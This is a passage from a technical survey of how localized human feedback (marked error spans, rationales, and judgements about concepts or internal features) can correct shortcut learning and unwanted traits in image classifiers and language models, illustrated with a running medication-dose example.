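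−w × log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the whole passage. Training can reduce p by changing a single token. In the dose answer, once the model has written "because adults take three", the word "doses" is a sensible continuation. Lowering the probability of "adults" is enough, and the annotator doesn't need to know which word to blame.

On translation from English to German, this method beat DPO with pairs built from the same annotations. It scored 2.94 and DPO scored 3.79 on an error measure where lower is better. Training the model to imitate all the translations gave 3.57. Leaving the marked words out of training lowered that to 3.49, and penalizing them lowered it to 3.33. The rest of the improvement, to 2.94, came from ignoring everything after the first error, which requires knowing only where that error starts. Ignoring that text made no difference on translation from Chinese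 to English.

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, compared training a model on entire corrected texts with training it only on the corrected tokens in those texts. The 32-billion-parameter model had to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in a given language or without commas. Scripts and GPT-5 found the first violation and replaced it, usually by changing only one or two tokens, and the model continued from there. Training the model to imitate the full texts raised compliance from 13% to 40.3%. Training on only the replaced tokens, with a penalty for drift on other tokens, raised it to 87%, and most of that gain remained without the penalty. Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer reached 64%.

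Marking where a fault is therefore helps even when no person does the marking. A human mark adds something only if the model couldn't have found the fault alone, and that varies with the task. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), language models rewrote weak passages in their own stories and essays, and professional writers ranked the results against other versions from 1 to 3, where 1 is best. The average rank was 1.99 whether a writer or a model had picked the passages. The writers' own edits averaged about 1.5 and the unedited texts about 2.5. In that setting, the quality of the rewriting mattered more than who did the marking. The study tested edited text, though, not models trained on it.

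Other faults are harder for models to find. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark translation errors, its marks scored an F1 of only 19 out of 100 against those of human annotators. Yakovleva and colleagues also trained their model to check its drafts against the user's requirements. It flagged and revised only 18% of the drafts that broke them, but 62% of those revisions succeeded. The dose shortcut is probably hard to find too. A model that has learned that adults take three doses may well miss that sentence when it looks for errors, yet rewrite it correctly once someone has marked it.

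### When annotators mark different passages

In the study of stepwise edits, all four annotators marked the same 100 items. Their agreement on which answer was better had a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible.

The researchers argue that this reflects incomplete marking more than conflicting judgements, because nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault. A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose an answer has 20 passages that every annotator would criticize if asked, and each annotator marks five of them at random. Two annotators will then share only 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 marks on average, even though they agree about all 20 passages. When annotators choose the better of two answers, they all judge the same thing, so their level of agreement isn't directly comparable with the level for marked passages.

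Some of the mismatch is also about where an error begins and ends. Annotators in the experiment by Wu and colleagues rarely marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a sentence or part of a sentence contained an error, though chance accounts for some of that agreement.

But incomplete marking explains only some of the differences between annotators. Three writers who edited the same 50 paragraphs for *Can AI writing be salvaged?* made 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. Their marks overlapped with a precision of 0.57, which fell to 0.23 when the category of fault also had to match. One writer called a phrase a cliché and another called it redundant. Both can be right, but they might lead to different rewrites. Showing annotators one another's marks and asking whether they agree would separate omissions from real disagreements.

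The harm from leaving a fault unmarked depends on the training method. In a minimal-edit pair, an unmarked fault appears in both answers, so the pair contains little information about it. A reward model that scores passages is trained to treat unmarked text as free of error, so every overlooked fault becomes a false label. Overseers who mark only the faults they find most striking can therefore supply good preference pairs but poor training data for an error detector.

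### When finer feedback does not help

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* that finer feedback made reward models for text-to-image generation worse. They trained one reward model directly on human ratings of the overall quality of about 5,000 images. Others predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether an image was distorted, bright or faithful to the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's ratings better and needed fewer labels. When each reward model picked images, people preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of cases and the attribute-based model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in 49.5%.

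The attributes may have been the wrong ones, or their scores may have been inaccurate, since AI models rather than people supplied them. To test the first possibility, the team replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule based on three known attributes. Feedback on those three produced a better reward model than the overall verdict did. Adding more attributes helped little, and feedback on only the wrong attributes sharply reduced performance.

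Asking about more attributes also takes more time. People took 52.7 seconds on average to say which image was better overall, and between 12.8 and 56.1 seconds to judge each attribute of image quality. Judging all eight attributes would take about 186 seconds, or 3.5 times as long as the overall judgement.

These annotators rated whole images and didn't mark regions, so the result is evidence against dividing quality into a fixed list of attributes, but not against locating faults. A list of error types for marked passages carries the same risk, though. If the annotators of the dose answer could choose only between "too long", "unclear" and "rude", none of their labels would describe the false reason. A pilot study for the stepwise edits reduced this risk by having three annotators explain their marks in their own words before anyone drew up the list of reasons.

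## Does marking the evidence a model should use change what it uses?

An overseer can give a rationale even if the dose model answers only "100 mg", because the overseer marks the doctor's order. The overseer could highlight "three doses" as relevant and also strike out "adult" as irrelevant.

*Explanation-guided learning* uses such marks in training to change which evidence a model relies on. Most experiments involve image classifiers, and in these the marks changed what a model used, most reliably when developers used them to alter the training inputs. Penalizing a model for relying on the wrong evidence often improved the apparent reasons for its answers more than it improved the answers.

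### Penalizing the wrong evidence

An *attribution map* is an estimate of how much each part of an input affected a model's output. The classic form of explanation-guided learning compares this map with the annotator's marks and adds any disagreement to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss measures errors in the answers, and λ sets how much the explanation loss counts.

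Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the *input gradient* as the map. This is the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. Write A_d = 1 if the annotator marked feature d as irrelevant and 0 if not, and p_k for the probability that the model gives to class k. The explanation loss for one example is then

Σ_d ( A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k )²

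The penalty shrinks only the gradients of irrelevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant feature should be.

A linear model with two features shows the effect. Let x₁ be +1 if the order is for three doses and −1 if it is for four, and let x₂ be +1 for an adult and −1 for a child. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive result means three doses. Suppose every adult in the training data has a three-dose order and every child a four-dose order. With squared error as the task loss and the gradient of the output itself as the map, the total loss is

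(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λw₂²

Without the penalty, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. One such pair, w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.7, gives an adult with a four-dose order −0.3 + 0.7 = +0.4, which is the wrong answer. With the penalty, the only minimum is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which gives the same order −1, the right answer.

The training data never included an adult with a four-dose order. Outcome labels and group labels can correct this shortcut only if someone finds or writes such orders, so a rationale is especially useful when counterexamples are rare or impossible to collect.

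Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. A small network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When the team marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

In another test, two rules predicted the class of tiny coloured images, and the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

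Developers normally choose a setting like λ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but that fails if the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equally large.

### Altering the inputs instead

Developers can also use the same marks to hide the irrelevant part of an input, or to show only the relevant part, and train the model to give the original answer. In the linear model, hiding the patient's age means setting x₂ to 0. This adds a loss of (1 − w₁)², and the minimum is again w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Adding random noise with variance σ² to x₂ is, on average, exactly equivalent to penalizing the model's gradient with respect to x₂ with λ = σ².

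In a neural network the two approaches can have very different effects, because a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to a training example. Suppose a network computes tanh(5x₂), an S-shaped function of the patient's age that ignores the order. Its output is almost exactly +1 for adults and −1 for children. The curve is nearly flat at both points, with a slope of about 0.0009, so the squared gradient is less than 0.000001 and the penalty hardly affects the network, even though it relies on age alone. Hiding the age moves the output to 0, which gives a squared error of 1.

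Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) analysed this weakness mathematically in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They showed that, for a flexible family of functions, a gradient penalty at the training points suppresses a shortcut everywhere only if the function is very smooth. Keeping a network's weights small forces smoothness, but also makes it harder for the network to learn from valid features. They instead trained networks to give the right answer when the marked features were changed, including by the most damaging changes within a set range.

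This method works less well when the irrelevant regions are large. Suppose D irrelevant features each match the answer exactly, while the one relevant feature has noise of variance 1/K. Training with random changes to the irrelevant features gives the relevant feature a weight of only K/(K + D), because independent changes to many features average out. With K = 10 and D = 90, the weight is 10%. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining input changes with the gradient penalty, which cut errors by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

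### A direct comparison

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared the two uses of marks under controlled conditions. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs, and a network had to name the item from ten classes. Each version of the data contained one shortcut:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner;
- the subject of the background photograph;
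- a colour cast over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test it was random, so it matched in 10%. The rationale was the outline of the clothing. The researchers had built the images and knew the outlines exactly, so the outlines contained no annotator error.

They trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on a large photo collection. They tried four explanation losses from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) on each network.

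| Objective | Use of the marks | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Alters the input | Error in naming the item when only the item is visible |
| Uncertainty | Alters the input | Distance from equal class probabilities when the item is hidden |
| Invariance | Constrains the map | Share of attribution outside the item |
| Alignment | Constrains the map | 1 − cosine similarity between the map and the item's outline |

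Altering the inputs raised accuracy on the random-shortcut test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and all the clear gains came from the sufficiency loss. The uncertainty loss rarely helped. The invariance and alignment losses raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution inside the item by up to 14 points. The transformer had less room to improve but showed the same pattern. Combining all four losses did not produce the sum of their benefits and sometimes eliminated the gain from sufficiency.

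For each setting, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the λ with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test itself, so these figures are, if anything, too high, and some of the 1.6 points may be luck.

In a second, more direct test of what the networks used, the researchers gave them images that contained only the item or only the shortcut. After training with sufficiency, networks that had relied on the corner square or a strongly correlated background did better on the item alone and worse on the shortcut alone. Many of them also lost some accuracy on ordinary images where the shortcut still worked, as expected if they had stopped using it.

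### Why the colour cast resisted correction

Hiding everything except the clothing removes the corner square and the background photograph, but not the colour cast, because the clothing is tinted too. A network trained on those images can still predict the class from the tint.

Penalizing attribution outside the clothing leaves the same gap, because the network can get the tint from a shirt's pixels, which are inside the rationale, where attribution isn't penalized. Invariance and alignment compared better with sufficiency on this shortcut than on the other two, mainly because sufficiency had lost its advantage.

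A rationale marks a location, so it could not separate the colour cast from everything else in the marked area. The same problem can occur in text. If all the three-dose orders in the training data came from a clinic that types in capitals, an overseer who highlights "THREE DOSES" also highlights the capitals. To correct the colour cast, someone has to recognize that colour is the problem. Developers can then train on randomly tinted images, without any outlines.

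### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it matches what people expect, and *faithful* if it reflects what affects the model's output. A map that highlights the corner square is implausible, but faithful if the network uses the square. Penalizing the map rewards plausibility directly, but improves faithfulness only if the network's behaviour changes along with the map.

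Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by blanking out pixels in the order the map ranked them. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change quickly when the top-ranked pixels are blanked first and slowly when the bottom-ranked ones are. In one setting with the corner square, the combined objective made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, and made its explanations more plausible, but its faithfulness scores fell. The researchers suggest that training had shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's behaviour.

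They also made maps with six different methods. Plausibility improved most clearly for the three that use gradients, as the penalty does. It improved less, and less consistently, for the three that hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Some of the improvement was therefore specific to the kind of map that training had optimized.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found a similar mismatch in chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts, the shortcut was the imaging centre, since one of the two centres supplied 90% of the ill patients in the training data and the test data reversed this. For pneumonia, the shortcut was whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. The team used a circle that excluded the image edges as the rationale for hearts, and boxes around the diseased areas for pneumonia.

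In the table, AUC is the chance that the network ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. Overlap is the area shared by the rationale and the most important part of the gradient map, divided by the total area the two cover together.

| Training method | Heart AUC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
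| Scramble pixels outside the rationale | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Match internal activations for full and scrambled images | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalize gradients outside the rationale (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, an overseer who chose the network with the best map would have picked one with an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. The method with the best AUC had a slightly worse map than ordinary training.

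Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern from inside the rationale and still respond to similar patterns outside it. A shortcut can also lie inside the rationale, as the colour cast did. They caution that their datasets were small and their shifts extreme. Guidance also did harm when there was no shortcut to remove. Matching the activations lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia data without the correlation.

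In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) report an even sharper mismatch. They trained a network to classify skin lesions and penalized attribution to irrelevant image regions, as mapped by a method called GradCAM. The network's measured focus on those regions fell from 35.2% to 0.9% on GradCAM's maps, but only from 63.6% to 34.7% on maps from another method, LIME. Accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

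However, average accuracy can hide a correction that affects only a minority of images. A later study of skin-lesion images measured worst-group accuracy and did find a gain.

### The case for constraining attributions

That study is *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025). Its premise is that gradient penalties underperform because the gradient at a single point is an unreliable measure of what a network uses. Its explanation loss is the largest gradient of the marked features anywhere near the example:

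max over changes ξ smaller than ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

Here m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so only irrelevant features change. For the network that computes tanh(5x₂), the slope is 0.0009 at the training points but 5 halfway between them. If ε is large enough to reach that midpoint, the penalty is 5.

Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried random sampling, a search for the worst change, and a calculation that gives a guaranteed upper limit. The table's last column gives worst-group accuracy for the guaranteed limit, except for film reviews, where they used the search.

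| Dataset | Ordinary training | Penalty of Ross and colleagues | Combined method of Heo and colleagues | Robust penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with corner squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with added patches | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| Skin lesions, some with real patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% |
| Film reviews with added words | 0.1% | 64.7% | – | 83.0% |

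In the film-review data, every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while the test reviews contained one of the two words at random. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to the dose shortcut, because a single word is enough to predict the answer in training. The review results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points for the robust penalty and 20 for the ordinary one.

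Even the ordinary penalty raised worst-group accuracy on the digits by 63 points, which seems hard to reconcile with the gain of at most 1.6 points that Dembinsky and colleagues found. Part of the difference arises because Dembinsky and colleagues averaged over all test images and included weak shortcuts. But Friedrich and colleagues also measured average accuracy on clothing images with corner squares, and the same penalty raised it from 58.3% to 89.4%.

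The form and strength of the penalty probably matter too. Invariance penalizes the share of attribution outside the item, and a network can reduce that share by becoming more sensitive to the item without becoming less sensitive to the shortcut. The invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the task loss, although Ross and colleagues advise making the two about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues report, however, that raising λ further had little effect on the maps. Their results are therefore strong evidence against judging a correction by its map, but weaker evidence against attribution penalties in general.

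Ying and colleagues also give evidence that the marks themselves can improve accuracy. They note that earlier methods for answering questions about images became more accurate even with random marks, presumably because the extra loss made the networks smoother. Their own method improved accuracy on shifted test data by up to 4.7 points, and random marks didn't reproduce the gain. They also found that predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible.

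Smoothness may still partly explain why other methods succeed. When Ghitu and colleagues kept the usual penalty on large weights at full strength, methods that relied on it did about equally well regardless of how many examples were marked.

Marks can also come from physical theory, which is a better source than an annotator's impression. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) uses the physical stress field around the tip of a crack as the target for a network's explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues cite it as a case where constraining attributions can help, because the target is tied to the cause of what the network has to detect. Most annotators have no such theory, so *Where Not to Learn* (2026) treats human marks as weak and possibly incomplete supervision rather than the truth about causes.

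Results are more mixed for networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) penalized irrelevant nodes' share of the total gradients. On artificial graphs with two classes, four kinds of network improved from 51–60% accuracy to 71–74%, but the standard deviation across five runs was about 20 points. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, three of the four improved, but none exceeded 34% accuracy. Discouraging a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the valid evidence well.

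### Which examples to mark, and how much of them

Annotators would need a long time to mark every input, and they may not have to. On the digits with corner squares, the version of the robust penalty with a guaranteed limit worked about as well with 20% of the images marked as with all of them marked.

Younesian and colleagues tried to choose the most useful graphs to mark. Their most promising rule picks graphs where the attribution is concentrated on a few nodes, because networks tend to learn simple shortcuts first and rely on them heavily. With fewer than 20% of the digit graphs marked, this rule did about 2 points better than random choice for three kinds of network and 5 points worse for the fourth. On the artificial graphs it reached only 50–67%, compared with 71–74% when every graph was marked. These results don't yet show that choosing graphs this way saves annotators much work.

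The accuracy of the marks mattered more than their number. When Ghitu and colleagues deliberately damaged the marks on irrelevant regions, making them too large did the most harm, because the penalty then suppressed valid evidence as well. Making them too small did little harm. Annotators marking irrelevant evidence should therefore leave doubtful parts unmarked. But the marks have to cover every important shortcut, since a network that can no longer use one may rely more heavily on another.

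Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for overseers who don't know what to mark. Developers train a network, automatically mark whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, and train another. After a few rounds they have several networks that use different evidence, and an expert picks the one that uses the best evidence. On the digits with corner squares, the second network already matched ordinary accuracy. The expert still has to judge the evidence from an attribution map, which is risky if the map is unfaithful.

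When a shortcut takes the same form everywhere, a program can mark every occurrence. Ghitu and colleagues used an automatic method to compile a list of suspect words in film reviews, so no annotator had to read through the reviews and strike words out. An overseer who checked such a list would judge each word once for thousands of reviews.

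## Can one judgement about a concept correct many examples?

Most shortcuts are harder to search for than a word in a film review. A hospital's watermark may appear on X-rays in different corners, sizes and shades of grey, so a search for identical pixels would miss most copies. But a network that relies on the watermark has to detect it in all these forms. If developers can find the feature inside the network that responds to the watermark, the overseer can judge the watermark irrelevant once, and that judgement holds for every image containing it. With span annotations, someone would have to mark the watermark in each image.

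In experiments, a few clicks on unwanted features corrected image classifiers, and 67 judgements corrected a small language model. The corrections depend on how well the overseer's concept matches the feature the model uses.

### Models built from named concepts

The match is easiest to arrange if developers build the concepts into the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained classifiers that first predict concepts people can name and then predict the answer from those concepts alone:

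ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g turns the input x into a list of concept values, and f turns those values into an answer. A dose model might use g to read the daily amount, the number of doses and whether the patient is an adult, and then use f to calculate the dose from only these three values.

Training requires the true value of every concept for each training example. Developers can train g and f separately, or together with the loss

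answer loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

One test used knee X-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The jointly trained concept model had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Another test used photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The concept model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

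The concepts also made the model somewhat less dependent on the background for identifying species. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, but the concept model's rose only to 48.2%. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appears against many backgrounds in training, and the model is less likely to associate it with any of them. Koh and colleagues caution that a different set of concepts might not help.

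### Correcting a value or removing a concept

Suppose the dose model misreads a four-dose order as a three-dose order. An overseer can change the value from three to four, and f then gives the right dose. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the X-rays, supplying the true values of two concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But each correction applies to a single case, and the model may misread the next order in the same way.

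Correcting values also can't fix the dose shortcut. The linear model from the previous section, with weights of 0.3 on the order and 0.7 on the patient's age, outputs three doses for an adult with a four-dose order even when both values are correct. The overseer has no value to correct, because the fault is in how the model uses age. If the overseer removes age by setting its weight to zero, the result becomes −0.3, which means four doses, and the change applies to every other order too.

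### Clicking on unwanted concepts

Labelling every concept in every training example is expensive. *Part-prototype networks* avoid this by learning their own concepts, in the form of small patches from the training images. The network compares each part of a new image with these patches, or prototypes, and adds up the matches to score each class. The strength of a match is

activation = ln[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

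where d is the distance between the network's internal representations of the prototype and the image part, and ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, an identical part has an activation of 9.2, and one at a distance of 1 has an activation of 0.7.

A shortcut can affect the answer only if some prototype responds to it, so an overseer can look for shortcuts by inspecting the prototypes. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, built a tool for this called ProtoPDebug. It works in rounds:

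1. For each prototype, the program shows the training images that activate it most, with the matching area highlighted.
2. The overseer clicks to mark a highlighted area as unwanted or as especially good.
3. The program cuts out the marked area and adds it to a list of forbidden or valid concepts. The overseer chooses whether a forbidden concept applies to one class or to all of them.
4. The developers fine-tune the network with two extra losses, and the next round begins. The process ends when the overseer finds no unwanted prototypes.

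The *forgetting loss* is the strongest activation between a class's prototypes and its forbidden cut-outs, averaged over classes. The *remembering loss* is the negative of the weakest activation between a class's prototypes and its valid cut-outs, also averaged over classes. Minimizing them pushes prototypes away from forbidden concepts and towards valid ones. Because the forgetting loss compares prototypes with the cut-outs rather than with marked training images, one mark affects the whole class. The mark also still applies in later rounds, so the network can't easily relearn the shortcut.

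Bontempelli and colleagues compared this concept-level feedback with pixel-level marks on five bird species. They added a coloured square at a random position to the training images of three species, with a different colour for each, but not to the test images. ProtoPDebug received three marks, one per colour, and did as well as a network trained on images without squares. IAIA-BL, the pixel-level method, penalizes prototypes for activating on pixels that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. It did no better than an uncorrected network when three images were marked, and it didn't match the network trained without squares even when every training image was marked. The team used the penalty strength from the original IAIA-BL paper and got inconsistent results with other values, so a better setting might narrow the gap.

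The published version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* adds a test with real users. The shortcuts were natural backgrounds such as sky and branches, and ten laypeople per round judged whether each highlighted patch showed part of the bird or only background. They took six seconds per image on average and agreed 96% of the time. After two rounds of corrections, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. With ten prototypes and five images for each, one person needs about five minutes per round, so ten people need 50 minutes in total. Agreement was so high that one or two people might have been enough.

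Once the network could no longer use one kind of background as a shortcut, it sometimes used another, such as the sea, so the tool needs several rounds of correction. Chest X-rays were a harder test because the shortcuts came from how hospitals took and annotated the images. Four rounds of inspection, with corrections from the researchers themselves, raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54, a large gain that still left a poor detector.

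### Why removal is not enough

Deleting a concept is simpler than fine-tuning against it, but it can leave a model with nothing to base its predictions on. If the linear dose model had put all its weight on the patient's age, removing that concept would make it output zero for every order. Other concepts may also carry the deleted information. If the model has a concept for children's clinics, it can still infer who is an adult.

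Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, therefore follow removal with a method called CBDebug, which turns judgements about concepts into weights on training examples. It first records how strongly each removed concept appears in every example. It then pairs these scores with the class labels, shuffles the labels to make a second set of pairs, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If η is the classifier's estimate that a pair is from the shuffled set, the example's weight is

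η / (1 − η)

This weight is large for examples that go against the shortcut. Suppose 100 orders consist of 45 adults with three doses, 5 adults with four, 5 children with three and 45 children with four. If age and number of doses were unrelated, each group would have 25 orders. A perfect classifier would therefore give each adult with a three-dose order a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and each adult with a four-dose order a weight of 25/5, or 5. After weighting, all four groups count equally, so the overseer has produced the balanced groups that made last-layer retraining work without labelling any individual order.

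Reweighting can't help a group with no examples, and it makes training unstable when a group has very few. CBDebug therefore also alters images that fit the shortcut, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water while keeping the label "waterbird".

Six users chose the concepts to remove from two kinds of model. PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts in the form of image patches, and Post-hoc CBM has 10 to 30 concepts described in words, such as "beach". The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MetaShift, another image dataset with a known shortcut.

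| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but hurt Post-hoc CBM, probably because the smaller set of concepts left it with fewer alternatives. Ordinary retraining on the same biased data brought the shortcut back in other forms. On Waterbirds, "water" and "bamboo" replaced removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest". CBDebug did better than both in every column, although its result for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 points.

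ProtoPDebug produced no gain here, unlike in its earlier results. One possible reason is that users gave feedback only once, whereas Bontempelli and colleagues repeated the process until no unwanted prototypes remained. Backgrounds also vary far more than coloured squares, so a few cut-outs may not represent them well.

Enouen and Galhotra also used a language model to choose the concepts to remove. On CelebA, this raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

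### Judging features inside a language model

An ordinary language model has no layer of named concepts, and its single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can look for more meaningful units with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates the model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

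Each vᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features in a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance, and found 67 features that mattered. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated language, and switched them off.

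The test data for the table contain equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Matches gender" is how often the classifier chooses the profession associated with the person's gender in the training data, so 50% means no reliance on gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
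| Features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched training on balanced data without using any male nurses or female professors, the counterexamples that group labels depend on. Retraining on the biased data helped here, perhaps because the unwanted features stayed switched off and few substitutes remained. The type of unit also mattered. When the team switched off 55 neurons instead of features, choosing them with the help of the balanced data, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

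The researchers made the judgements themselves, on a model far smaller than current ones, and don't report how long they took. Training the autoencoders also takes a lot of computing power, though it only has to be done once per model.

Developers can also remove a concept during training instead of afterwards. In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, they remove the unwanted direction v from the model's activations h at each training step:

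h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. While the concept is missing, training can't reduce the loss by relying on it, so the model has to learn the task in some other way.

### Keeping a concept out of the reward

The same idea works on preference data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and show them to a user before training. The user then decides which of these concepts the model may learn. If s is the score for an unwanted concept, such as flattery, developers can replace the reward r with

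r′ = r − λs

Suppose a plain answer has a reward of 2.0 and a flattering one has a reward of 2.6, with 0.8 of that coming from flattery. If both are equally likely at the start and β is 1, optimal training makes the flattering answer e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely as the plain one. Setting λ = 1 removes the 0.8 from the flattering answer's reward, which falls to 1.8, and the answer becomes only about 0.8 times as likely as the plain one. The user's single judgement about flattery changes every comparison in which flattery affects the reward.

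Bhalla and colleagues show that developers can achieve much the same effect by filtering the data, steering the model's activations towards the concept during training, or changing the prompt. Changing the prompt takes the least work. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. Without the instruction, the trained model still wrote in capitals, but in English. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training put less pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

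To compare the methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. All four methods reduced the traits considerably, but filtering out single tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer. The team already knew which traits to look for, so the experiment tests how well the methods correct unwanted concepts more than how well they find them.

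Someone can also turn a named concept into new training pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length. Across the features, the correlation was +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Further training on such pairs reduced the average mismatch with human preferences by only 6.9%.

### Using a model's features as the reward

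A concept can also supply the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts. They trained *probes* on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes are small classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations. One probe located factual claims in the model's answers, and a second estimated whether each was false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct the suspect claims, and two more probes scored its retractions and corrections to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

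The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 from successful retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. The number of claims per answer barely changed when no corrections were inserted, so the model didn't achieve this by saying less.

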